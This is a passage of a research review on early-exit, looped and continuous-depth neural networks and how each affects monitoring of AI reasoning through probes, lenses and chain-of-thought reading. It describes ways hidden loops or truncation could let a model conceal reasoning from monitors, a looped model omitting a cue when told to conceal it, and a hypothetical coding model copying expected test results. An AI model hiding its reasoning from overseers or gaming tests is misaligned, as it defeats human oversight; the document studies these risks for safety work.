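A language model can decide separately for each token when to exit. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) built one such method, CALM, on a model that normally uses eight layers to produce each token. They trained the model with a loss at every layer and weighted the last layer's loss eight times as heavily as the first's.

"Confident Adaptive Language Modeling" (CALM) compared three measures of confidence: the gap between the two highest token probabilities, the similarity between a layer's state and the one below, and a small classifier trained to predict whether the early token would match the last layer's. The probability gap generally let the model stop earliest. The confidence threshold for stopping was set by a statistical test on sample prompts, which guarantees with 95% probability that the average difference from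 the full model's output stays within a chosen tolerance. With the probability gap, CALM summarised news articles 1.4 to 3.5 times as fast as the full model, depending on the tolerance.

Each layer of a transformer uses the states of earlier tokens, and some of these are missing if an earlier token exited early. CALM fills in the missing states by copying the exit layer's state to all the layers above. To test the copying on its own, Schuster and colleagues let the model stop at the first layer whose top token matched the last layer's, which a real system could not identify without running all the layers. The model used an average of 1.53 layers per token, and its summaries scored 38.24 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, compared with 38.32 for the full model.

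Copying did almost no damage to the summaries, but it could mislead a monitor. A record of the model's states would have an entry for every layer, but all the entries above the exit would be identical. A probe trained on real upper-layer states would therefore receive a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) uses a single head for all layers. During training, it skips layers at random, later ones more often, and adds a loss at the intermediate exits. Elhoushi and colleagues continued training several of Meta's Llama models this way. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing between. On Wikipedia text, the perplexity of Llama 2 7B at its middle layer fell from 1,900 to 8.12. At the last layer it barely changed, from 4.32 to 4.30.

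Even so, the middle layer was much less accurate than the whole model. On a set of open-ended factual questions, its accuracy rose from almost zero to 4%, compared with 23% at the last layer. Exit training also did more damage to a newer model, Llama 3 8B. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 66.5% to 60.5% even when every layer ran.

LayerSkip has a second mode that avoids most of the problem for monitors. The early layers draft several tokens, and the remaining layers then check them all at once. The model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first disagreement and replaces the token there. This made generation 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast in the main tests. The later layers still run on the drafted tokens, so a probe in those layers gets real states, slightly later than usual.

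### What newer models can skip

Early exit seems to work less well in newer language models. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested models that hadn't been trained for it. Their stopping rule was unrealistically favourable because it used information that wouldn't be available in advance, namely how closely each layer's output scores matched the last layer's. They then measured the largest share of layers each model could skip while losing no more than five percentage points of accuracy. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b could skip the most, at 7.3%.

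Wei and colleagues also followed an older model, Pythia, through its training. Its middle layers became less like its last layer, which they interpreted as specialisation, with the middle layers doing intermediate work and the final layers determining the answer. Instruction tuning, which teaches a trained model to follow requests, made the answer form in even later layers, but larger models generally had more layers they could skip. The skipping tests covered only models without exit training, so they don't show how much early exiting a method like LayerSkip could recover.

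A trained head added partway through an otherwise unchanged model only partly reproduces the full model's predictions. In *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), the final head of Mistral 7B, applied about halfway through the layers, chose the same token as the full model 5.5% of the time. A head trained briefly for that depth raised agreement to 30.2%, but its high-confidence predictions were not reliably correct. Longer training on three models brought agreement to between 35% and 53%.

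Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, made early exit work better in unchanged models by setting a separate exit threshold for each kind of text. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, he required that 90% of the tokens that exited early be ones the full model might plausibly have chosen. Arithmetic problems met this standard with a threshold of 0.30, while explanations in Chinese needed 0.98. At these thresholds, 96% of the arithmetic tokens exited halfway through the layers, compared with 8% of the Chinese ones. A probe in the upper half would therefore cover most of the Chinese text but only about one arithmetic token in 28.

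With a common threshold of 0.85, the 7-billion-parameter version ran an estimated 1.13 to 1.38 times as fast, and laptop timings were within 2% of the estimates. Kaplan also cites speed-ups of 1.71 to 2.16 times on mathematics and code for River-LLM, another 2026 method that needs no retraining.

His arithmetic results show how badly a fast model can fail while appearing to match the original. Each model answered 60 problems, with exits halfway up:

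| Model | Correct with all layers | Correct at threshold 0.85 | Correct at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 11 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 34 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 40 | 28 |

When the 7-billion-parameter model got only 12 problems right, 87% of its tokens met the plausibility standard, the highest share for any of the seven kinds of text. A typical response has about 200 tokens, and perhaps five of them give the answer, so errors in those five hardly affect the average. The early-exit model, asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, wrote a fluent introduction and then "Miles: 1000", a number that appears nowhere in the problem.

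This matters for monitoring because an average could likewise hide the few tokens that reveal misbehaviour. A full trace and a truncated one also can't simply be compared, because they may lead to different answers.

### Reading a layer's current answer

Exit training helps the monitor in one way: once a layer has a working head, anyone can read the answer the network would give if it stopped there. In LayerSkip, the fall in perplexity from 1,900 to 8.12 directly measures how much more readable the middle layer became. *Skim and Skip* (2026), a study of systems that search across text and images, similarly found that training a chosen layer to retrieve the right item consistently improved retrieval at that layer. In the version trained at layer 12, that layer ranked the right item first 50.6% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the last layer.

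Researchers also try to read layers not trained for the purpose. The logit lens applies the model's final head directly to an intermediate state. It works tolerably on some models, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found it unreliable on others. In more than half the layers of two models they examined, its top prediction was often just the input token. They argued that layers may represent the same feature in different ways, so a head built for the last layer misreads earlier ones.

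Their tuned lens adds a translation step:

logit lens: head(h)

tuned lens: head(A × h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, and A and b are a matrix and a list of numbers fitted separately for each layer while the model's own weights stay fixed. They are fitted to make the translated prediction match the last layer's prediction as closely as possible, rather than the correct answer, so the fitting does not push the lens to learn facts that the model hasn't learned.

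The exit heads in Kaplan's experiments are tuned lenses that the model uses to generate tokens. At the middle layer of a half-billion-parameter model, the final head alone produced an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time, while the fitted exit head did so 61–78% of the time. Much of the information was already present at that layer, but in a form the final head could not use.

A lens leaves the computation unchanged, which helps someone studying the original model. Exit training changes the layer itself to make its answer more readable, so the monitor gets a clearer reading of a somewhat different model. Lenses, however, are weaker on unfamiliar material. A lens Kaplan fitted to prose gave acceptable tokens 66% of the time on prose and 17% on code. A monitor looking for unusual behaviour could easily have the same problem.

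Belrose and colleagues tested whether the sequence of lens predictions could expose prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. They recorded the probability of each possible answer at every layer and flagged inputs with an abnormal sequence. This method detected the attacks perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. A simpler detector, which measured only how unusual the model's state was at the middle layer, did at least as well on eight of the nine.

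The detector that follows the predictions through every layer would lose part of its input whenever the model exited early, but the simpler detector would lose nothing as long as the model ran past the middle layer. Early exit therefore need not weaken a monitor if the signal it uses appears before the model stops.

A readable answer reveals little about how the network reached it. Elhoushi and colleagues traced an unmodified Llama model as it completed a Python function. Its top prediction was "range" as early as layer 7, changed to something else between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range". A monitor that saw only the final token would have missed these changes, but the sequence doesn't reveal what caused them. Likewise, an exit head on the medical model that Bürger and colleagues studied might show when a diagnosis appeared without revealing that the patient's sex had influenced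 it.

Identifying which features cause a model's output requires an intervention, so Belrose and colleagues removed individual features from a model's hidden states and measured how much the output changed. The features that most affected the tuned lens's output also tended to most affect the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at the layer they reported. This is good evidence that the lens relies on features the model uses, but it doesn't show the steps that turned those features into an answer.

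Exit training might even make those steps harder to find. It rewards a layer for giving the final answer, not for keeping intermediate results. If the middle layers of newer models do specialise in intermediate work, the two tasks could compete for the same capacity. Llama 3 8B's losses are consistent with such competition but don't establish it. Training the same probes on a model before and after LayerSkip would test this fairly directly.

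### Stopping a written chain of thought

A developer can also stop a model partway through its written reasoning and make it answer. Each step skipped is then a token of text. If the model's weights are unchanged, this truncates the trace, whereas length penalties train the model to write shorter text.

The crudest method inserts the marker that ends the reasoning once the model reaches a set limit. *TERMINATOR* (2026) uses a probe to try to choose a better stopping point. Training a probe to recognise the exact stopping point failed because a chain of thought can run to 32,000 tokens with only one such point, so a probe that always predicts "no" is almost always right. TERMINATOR instead trains its probe to predict, at each position, whether the final answer has already appeared. This provides many positive examples, and the probe can still stop the model after missing the first opportunity.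 According to the paper, stopping based on confidence risks premature conclusions.

If such a probe worked perfectly, it would discard only text written after the answer had settled, such as repeated checks. A fixed limit could also cut off reasoning that would have changed the answer. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has 2,000 tokens to find the shortest total distance Suzanne could walk in February if she walks four miles every third day.

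The model used 453 tokens understanding the question and 354 on a first attempt, which assumed that the walks start on the first day and gave 40 miles. It then used 991 tokens, half its limit, on redundant checking that confirmed this answer. In the last 204 tokens, it began to consider walks on days 3, 6, 9 and so on, which would have led to the correct answer of 36 miles. It reached the limit before it could finish, and answered 40.

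One example can't show how often a limit on reasoning changes a model's answer, but a drop in accuracy gives a minimum. Hou and colleagues found that accuracy drops noticeably as the limit gets tighter on a model that hasn't been retrained. If a limit lowers accuracy by five percentage points, it must have changed the answer in at least 5% of cases. The true share may be higher, because some cuts replace one wrong answer with another, and some stop the model before it abandons a right answer.

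The text that remains can still be useful. In the puzzle, a monitor would see that the model was reconsidering its answer when the limit arrived, which is a good reason to distrust the 40. Text written after the answer has settled may also matter, even though it isn't needed for accuracy. For example, a coding model might decide on a program and only later write that the program works by copying the expected test results. A rule that stops the reasoning once the answer has settled would remove that sentence. Since the model is unchanged, the developer can let it continue from the cut in suspicious cases and read what it might have written.

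## Looped language models that choose how often to repeat their layers

A looped language model, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same layers several times before it produces each token, so it can reason at some length without writing anything. Each reasoning step is one loop through those layers, and the intermediate results stay in hidden states, which makes this a form of latent reasoning. If a penalty on written text leads such a model to reason in its loops instead, a monitor that reads only the text will miss that reasoning.

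### Stopping rules from the Universal Transformer to Ouro

The design goes back to *Universal Transformers* (2018), by Dehghani and colleagues. Their model applies one shared block to every position in a text and gives each position its own ACT halting unit. Once a position halts, the model copies its state forward until every position has halted or the loops reach a maximum. ACT's ponder cost penalises each extra loop. The model's average error on bAbI was 0.29% with ACT and 0.47% without it. Many later versions nevertheless dropped ACT while keeping the shared layers, according to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026).

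Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), has no halting unit. It has two entry layers, four layers that it repeats and two exit layers, so for r loops:

depth = 2 + 4r + 2

That makes 36 layers at 8 loops and 132 at 32, with the same number of weights. During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32. Training neither penalised loops nor rewarded stopping after varied numbers of them, and whoever runs the model chooses how many to use. Geiping and colleagues found that the hidden state settles faster on some text than on other text, so a user could also end the looping once the state has nearly stopped changing. Each extra loop delays the answer, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that standard software stores a separate set of intermediate values for every loop.

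Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance and several universities, has a learned stopping rule. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter version with 24 layers and a 2.6-billion-parameter version with 48. Both run the whole stack up to four times, for a maximum depth of 96 or 192 layers. After each loop, an exit gate gives a probability of stopping, defined as in PonderNet. The model adds up the resulting exit probabilities and stops when the total reaches a threshold that the user sets.

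If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the exit probabilities for those loops are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, which leaves 0.2 for the fourth. The running totals are 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the model stops after two loops with a threshold of 0.5 and after three with a threshold of 0.7.

Ouro's training loss rewards the gate for spreading its exits:

total loss = expected task loss − β × entropy of the exit probabilities

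With four possible exits, the entropy is 2 bits if all are equally likely and zero if the gate always picks the same one. A gate that always stops after one loop therefore scores as badly on this term as one that always runs all four. PonderNet's geometric prior, by contrast, penalises late exits more than early ones. Zhu and colleagues added the entropy term because the gate otherwise drifted towards always using the last loop. Later loops usually predicted better, so the gate favoured them, and they then received more of the training and improved further.

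A second stage of training freezes the language model and adjusts only the gate. The gate learns to continue if the latest loop reduced the prediction loss by more than 0.005, and otherwise to stop. This threshold acts as a mild penalty on each loop, since under the published formula the gate's target probability of continuing is still 0.44 after a loop that brought no improvement. Because the layers don't change in this stage, an early exit truncates the trace of hidden states rather than compressing it.

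In *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025), a component called a router decides how many loops each token gets. Some versions add a loss that encourages the router to use the available loop counts evenly, without penalising loops. When the researchers gave this loss ten times the weight, average accuracy on standard tests fell from 39.4% to 38.5%, about the same as when they assigned loop counts at random (38.7%).

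Several later models do not choose how many times to loop. Nanbeige4.2-3B always runs its 22 layers twice, while Parcae and Rec-OLMo, like Huginn, train with a random number of loops and have no exit gate. Unlike Huginn, Ouro and Mixture-of-Recursions, the Universal Transformer explicitly penalises loops while its layers are still being trained.

### What Ouro's exit gate learned

When Zhu and colleagues fixed the number of loops, the smaller Ouro model scored 41% on the MMLU exam with one loop, 60% with two and 67% with three or four. With the fully trained gate, it scored 66% at an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 64% before the gate's second stage of training. A much simpler rule, which ended the looping once the hidden state had nearly stopped changing, scored within one or two percentage points of the trained gate. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de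 Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) also found that simple measures of confidence often match or beat learned gates.

The gate distinguishes less between tokens than those scores suggest. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, found that almost no tokens exited right after the first loop. Most exited after the second or third, depending on the threshold, and usually at the same loop as the token before. In the versions of Ouro trained to write out their reasoning, about 80% of generated tokens exited after the second loop at a threshold of 0.3.

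Mishra and colleagues blame the entropy term, because Ouro applies it to each token separately and so rewards the gate for being undecided about every one of them. They propose applying it to the average over a batch of tokens. The effect on a monitor follows from the definition of mutual information. If the model drew its exit at random from the gate's probabilities, the exit would carry this much information about the input:

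information = entropy of the average exit probabilities − average entropy for a single token

Ouro's term rewards the second quantity, which the formula subtracts, while the proposed change rewards the first. If every token has an equal chance of leaving at each of four loops, a monitor learns nothing about a token from the loop at which it leaves. If a quarter of the tokens are certain to leave at each loop, the average probabilities are the same, but the exit loop gives the monitor two bits of information. Rewarding varied exits can therefore make the loop count informative if the variety comes from differences between tokens, or useless if it comes from randomness within each token.

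*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also found little sign, in a small test, that the gate recognises difficult questions. The test used 50 questions and compared the gate's choices with the same mix of depths assigned at random. The gate did better only once, scoring 88% against 86.1%, a difference of less than one question.

Ouro's software runs all four loops for every token, even when the gate has chosen an earlier exit, because later tokens may need the stored values from each loop. Exiting early therefore saves no computation, but the fourth loop's state is still computed and a probe can read it. Mishra and colleagues avoid the extra loops by letting later tokens reuse the values from the loop where each earlier token stopped. This reduces the average depth by up to 30% at about the same accuracy, but a monitor can't read states from the skipped loops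 because they are never computed.

### Why long reasoning appears in text

An influential argument for monitoring written reasoning depends on how many layers a model can run between tokens. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary transformer has to pass any sufficiently long serial calculation through its text. The most severe harms, such as sabotage that avoids detection, probably require planning long enough to need this. Models learn to write from human language, so people can read the text by default. A monitor should therefore be able to see at least some of the reasoning behind the most dangerous behaviour.

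Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. A model may write down reasoning that it could have done internally, but they note that further training, for example with a length penalty, could remove the habit. Necessity is harder to remove, but it doesn't guarantee that monitoring will catch harmful behaviour. The model may write down harmless reasoning while doing the incriminating part inside its layers, it may come to give words private meanings, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning.

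Looping weakens the argument because it lets a model do more serial reasoning before it has to write. If a task takes 100 consecutive operations and each layer can do one, Huginn with 8 loops has 36 layers, so it needs at least three passes and has to write a token after each of the first two. With 32 loops it has 132 layers and can finish in one pass. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that models of this kind might not need to verbalise any of their thoughts.

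Experiments confirm that small looped models can learn to use the added depth. Zhu and colleagues trained networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions without writing any intermediate results. On expressions with 24 operations, a three-layer network answered 11% correctly. Repeating its layers four times raised this to 92%, while an ordinary network with 12 different layers reached 35%.

Loops may replace even more written steps than a count of layers suggests. Zhu and colleagues also studied how many loops a simplified transformer needs to find whether a chain of known facts connects one item to another. They proved that doubling the length of the longest chain adds only a constant number of loops, because each loop can join many partial chains at once. The proof assumes a different form of attention from Ouro's and a hidden state that grows with the number of items, so it doesn't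 describe what Ouro does.

Huginn's added depth would allow much more unwritten reasoning than its training taught it to do. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) told it to answer GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without writing any reasoning. It solved 4.47% with 8 loops and 4.93% with 32, so an extra 96 layers gained less than half a percentage point. More loops brought no further improvement. When Huginn wrote out its reasoning, it solved 24.87% under strict marking and 38.13% under more lenient marking.

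### Penalties on loops and penalties on tokens

A looped model that also writes a chain of thought can reason in its hidden loops or in the text. Penalising loops limits unwritten reasoning, but penalising written tokens may encourage it, because the model can avoid the penalty by moving a calculation into the loops. The two penalties could therefore have opposite effects on how much of the reasoning a reader can see. This is an inference from Korbak and colleagues' argument, and it depends on exactly what the developer penalises.

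Suppose a problem takes 12 consecutive loops through the shared layers. The model could write 12 tokens with one loop each, or three tokens with four loops each. A length penalty favours the three tokens, and a penalty on the average number of loops per token favours the 12. A penalty on the total number of loops favours neither, since both use 12. ACT's ponder cost is a total, because it adds up the cost over the whole sequence. In ordinary language-model training the text is fixed in advance, so penalising the total is equivalent to penalising the average. In reinforcement learning the model decides how much to write, so a penalty on total loops could also discourage writing, because every token needs at least one loop.

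The designs that don't penalise loops have nothing to offset a length penalty's pressure against written reasoning. Memory use may add to that pressure. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), the stored values for 64 written thinking tokens took up 2.1 to 3.3 times as much memory as the repeated part of the model, and every further token added to this.

The obvious test is to train the same looped model with each penalty in turn and measure what a monitor can learn from its text, but none of the experiments on looped models described here did this. One practical obstacle is that reinforcement learning needs fast text generation, and Zhu and colleagues found that the usual software for this is designed for models with a fixed depth. Their attempts to combine reinforcement learning with varying depth didn't improve the model.

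The closest experiment changed the number of loops without retraining the models. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) ran the reasoning versions of Ouro with four, six and eight loops on eight tasks. Each prompt contained a cue, such as the user's guess at the right answer. A second language model read the chain of thought and judged whether it acknowledged using the cue.

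The score comes from an earlier benchmark called MonitorBench. It is based on the minimum share of correct answers that the cue caused, estimated by comparing runs with and without the cue. A score of 100% means the monitor flagged at least that share. In some runs, the prompt also told the model to conceal its use of the cue. The table shows the smaller Ouro model's results under that instruction, on the three tasks where the score clearly fell.

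| Task | Score, 4 loops | Score, 8 loops | Tokens written, 4 loops | Tokens written, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% | 10,276 | 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% | 7,082 | 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% | 7,693 | 8,033 |

The model wrote slightly more at eight loops but revealed less about the cue. At four loops on one logic puzzle, the model repeatedly referred to the user's guess and treated it as the target. At six loops it used the guess to check its working, and at eight it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

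These results fit the idea that hidden computation can replace disclosure, but they support only part of the inference about penalties. The model didn't write less when it had more loops, and the experiment didn't penalise writing. The score changed little on the other five tasks, and it fell clearly only when the prompt asked for concealment. Eight loops is also twice the depth Ouro was trained for. Zhu and colleagues found that the larger Ouro model's score on olympiad problems fell from 76% at four loops to 39% at eight, although accuracy didn't fall much on most tasks in Wang and colleagues' tests.

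Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When told to conceal the cue, it averaged 78.75%, and the others ranged from 66% to 79%. Repeating layers therefore doesn't seem to make a model hard to monitor by itself. This is what we would expect from Korbak and colleagues' argument, since two loops of 22 layers give a depth of only 44, which some ordinary models match. However, Wang and colleagues cite a September 2026 post by Kuhn, evhu and Westover that, according to its title, found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable than normal ones in one setting. It is unknown whether any leading model uses loops, though *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does.

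### Reading the loops

If reasoning moves into the loops, a monitor needs a way to read hidden states. Lu and colleagues looked for a hidden chain of thought in Huginn by giving it short arithmetic problems and telling it to write only the answer. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model worked step by step, 6 should become a likely token in the early loops and 7 in later ones.

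Lu and colleagues read Huginn's hidden states with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first passes the state through the model's two exit layers. The model ran 16 loops, for a depth of 68 layers. On 67 problems it answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer both became more likely in the early loops, and the final answer was more likely than the intermediate result from the start. The order reversed at around the sixth loop in most examples, which might mean the model was revising its answer, but they found no clear sequence of steps.

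The readout also depended heavily on the lens. After the last of the four repeated layers, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits from the same state. After the first repeated layer, only the logit lens produced numbers. A monitor with the wrong lens could easily conclude that a state contained nothing about the calculation. A monitor could also mistake a number in the readout for part of the calculation when it played no part in reaching the answer.

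Ouro is easier to read because every loop ends at the same prediction head, and training gives some weight to each loop's predictions. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) recorded the top token after every loop in eight models. In six of them, including all four versions of Ouro, 76% to 89% of answer tokens were already settled after the first loop. Later loops mostly made the model more confident in the same token. In Huginn, only 33% were settled after one loop, and it took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to reach 90%.

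When Olszowiec and colleagues extended Ouro's runs to six loops, its own exit gate would have stopped the model three or four loops after the token was settled. A loop penalty could therefore remove a good deal of computation without changing most tokens. The top token changed between loops about as often on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones. Perhaps a model that writes out its working handles a harder problem by writing more tokens, each about as easy to predict as before.

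The few tokens that change in later loops may still be the important ones. Zhu and colleagues asked Ouro whether pairs of questions had the same meaning and recorded its answer after each loop. The answers after the second and fourth loops matched for only 361 of 1,000 pairs. They take this as evidence of faithful reasoning, because the model was still changing its answer instead of justifying one it had already reached.

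That interpretation is too generous. Yes-or-no answers chosen by coin toss would agree about half the time, so 36% agreement suggests that the two loops leaned towards opposite answers. Such a general shift could happen without any reasoning about the particular questions. Zhu and colleagues also didn't alter the intermediate states to see whether the final answer changed, which would have tested more directly whether the answer depended on those states.

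The disagreement also weakens their proposal to check an early loop's draft for harmful content before the model finishes. A monitor that relied on the second loop here would have been wrong about the final answer almost two-thirds of the time. They argue that early predictions align well with final ones, which may still be true of most tokens.

Even a probe with a perfect score may not be detecting the model's reasoning. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a tiny looped model on a task where some inputs leaked information about the reward, then trained probes on the state after every loop. The probes achieved an AUROC of 1.0 at every depth. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. But probes also scored 1.0 on the model before reinforcement learning and on the input alone, and a single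 bit recording whether the leak was present scored 0.99. The probes could therefore have succeeded by detecting only the leak, and not anything the loops did with it.

### Written and latent reasoning compared

The broadest comparison of written and latent reasoning used a different design, in which the model feeds a few hidden states back to itself as inputs instead of writing out steps. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* One version answered immediately, one wrote a chain of thought, and two used latent reasoning methods called CODI and SIM-CoT. CODI trains the model to reproduce the internal state that written reasoning leads to just before the answer. SIM-CoT also trains it to make each hidden state correspond to one written step.

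The tasks were GSM8K and ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense. Each prompt included a correct hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and the monitor had to identify cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Because the original models relied on hints to very different degrees, Ferreira and colleagues trained them further to use the hints. All four versions then answered more than 93% of questions correctly with a hint, while their accuracy without one hardly changed.

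Ferreira and colleagues trained two kinds of monitor. Text monitors read the written output or a logit-lens translation of the hidden states, while probes read the model's internal states as it produced the answer. The table gives average AUROC on the training tasks, calculated from the published scores on two unfamiliar tasks and the changes reported alongside them.

| Type of reasoning | Mathematics, text monitor | Mathematics, probe | Common sense, text monitor | Common sense, probe |
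|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Written | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Latent (CODI) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

In mathematics, the probes worked about equally well for each type of reasoning, and the text monitors nearly matched the probes when given translations of the hidden states. On common-sense questions, the text monitor did worst on the model that wrote out its reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task's structure and access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent.

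The researchers attribute the difference between tasks to contradictions in the text. When the hint changed a mathematical answer, that answer contradicted the last written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% in other cases. In common-sense questions, the chosen option was missing from the reasoning in 26% of cases where the hint had changed the answer and 7% of the others. A model can easily write a plausible defence of almost any common-sense answer, so the text reveals the hint less often. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the reasoning in hint-driven cases with reasoning from unrelated questions, and the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

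The logit lens, which translates hidden states into text, often recovered numbers from the calculation in mathematics but produced mostly unreadable fragments on common-sense questions. SIM-CoT's purpose-built decoder did no better on common-sense questions, where every translation followed the same uninformative pattern, beginning with "People".

Latent reasoning had a clearer disadvantage on unfamiliar questions. On SIQA, a set of questions about social situations that the monitors hadn't seen in training, the probe's score fell to 0.74 for CODI and to 0.53, almost chance, for SIM-CoT. It was 0.76 for written reasoning and 0.88 for the model that answered immediately. A developer who replaced a text monitor with a probe would need to test the probe on unfamiliar inputs, where a monitor may matter most.

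The probes may also have succeeded partly by recognising difficult questions rather than detecting the use of a hint. Because the hint was always correct, it could change an answer only when the model would otherwise have been wrong. If a model follows nearly every hint, the cases where the hint mattered are almost the same as the questions the model couldn't answer alone. Recognising difficulty would also explain why a probe worked so well on a model that did no intermediate reasoning. Testing a monitor that sees only the question, as Fatima did with the input to the looped model, would show how much of the score comes from difficulty alone.

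## Continuous-depth networks

A recurrent network, a stack of layers and a looped model all compute in separate steps, so running fewer steps usually leaves a monitor fewer states to read. A continuous-depth network changes its hidden state smoothly, so it has no separate steps to skip, but computing the change still takes time, which a developer can penalise.

### The path and the solver

Many image classifiers are residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the hidden state h:

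next h = h + f(h)

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, considered what happens as the layers become more numerous and the corrections smaller. In the limit, the state follows

dh/dt = f(h, t)

Time, t, replaces the layer number, and the neural network f gives the rate at which the state changes. An equation of this kind is an ordinary differential equation (ODE), so the design is called a neural ODE. The input sets the state at time 0, and the answer comes from the state at a later time, T.

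There is usually no formula for that later state, so a program called a solver approximates it. The simplest solver, Euler's method, evaluates f to get a direction, moves the state in that direction for a short time, and repeats. Suppose dh/dt = −h, and h starts at 1 and runs for one unit of time. Each step removes a quarter of the current value if the solver takes four steps, or an eighth if it takes eight.

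| Time | Euler, 4 steps | Euler, 8 steps | Exact path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.766 | 0.779 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.586 | 0.607 |
| 0.75 | 0.422 | 0.449 | 0.472 |
| 1 | 0.316 | 0.344 | 0.368 |

The four-step and eight-step runs approximate the same path, and the extra evaluations of f only make the approximation more accurate, so the eight-step run adds no reasoning. Solver steps are therefore not separate stages of reasoning, whereas an extra update in an ACT network can compute something new.

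Most neural ODEs use adaptive solvers, which choose their own step lengths. The solver makes two estimates of the next state from the same evaluations and treats the gap between them as its error. If the gap exceeds a tolerance that the user sets, the solver tries again with a shorter step. It always continues to time T, so the number of evaluations mainly reflects how hard the path is to follow. Chen and colleagues thought it unclear how to define the depth of such a network, so they used the evaluation count as a rough substitute and found that it rose during training.

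Their neural ODE misclassified 0.42% of handwritten digits, compared with 0.41% for a residual network with almost three times as many weights. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) reported that neural ODEs could not compete with residual networks on the harder images in ImageNet, a large set of photographs, but had succeeded in modelling physical systems and generating data.

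### Penalties that make the path easier to follow

A developer who wants fewer evaluations would ideally penalise their number, but this count, like the number of updates in ACT, is a whole number, so training cannot lower it directly (Kelly, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2020, *Learning differential equations that are easy to solve*). Neural ODE researchers instead penalise whatever forces the solver to take short steps.

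*How to Train Your Neural ODE* (Finlay, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) penalises two quantities, each added up along the path. The first is kinetic energy, the square of the state's speed. A state that goes from 0 to 1 in one unit of time at constant speed has an energy of 1. If it covers the same distance at double speed and then stops, its energy is 2² × 0.5 = 2. Detours also add energy, so the path with the least energy is a straight line at constant speed. The second quantity is the Jacobian norm, which measures how strongly f responds to small changes in the state. When it is large, the state's speed and direction can change abruptly.

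Finlay and colleagues tested both penalties together on a network that learns to turn images into random noise and back. Training time fell from 68.5 to 24.4 hours on handwritten digits and from 91.3 to 31.8 hours on small photographs, with almost no change in how well the network modelled the images. Some of the saving came from switching to a simpler solver with fixed steps, which the penalties made possible.

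Kelly and colleagues penalise higher derivatives of the path. The first derivative is the state's velocity, the second is its acceleration, and the third is the rate at which the acceleration changes. If the second derivative is zero everywhere, the path is a straight line at constant speed. A zero third derivative also allows constant acceleration, as in the arc of a thrown ball. More sophisticated solvers can follow such an arc in long steps, so a developer who uses such a solver doesn't need to make the path straight.

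In *Opening the Blackbox*, Pal, Ma and colleagues (2021) penalised the solver's error estimates, which it has to compute anyway. They also tried penalising stiffness, a property of equations that forces common solvers to take very short steps. The first three results in the table are from experiments by Kelly and colleagues, and the rest are from experiments by Pal, Ma and colleagues.

| Penalty | Task | Evaluations without penalty | Evaluations with penalty | Change in performance |
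|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy and Jacobian norm | Modelling images of digits | 149 | 104 | Loss 1.5% higher |
| Higher derivatives | Modelling images of digits | 149 | 92 | Loss 0.6% higher |
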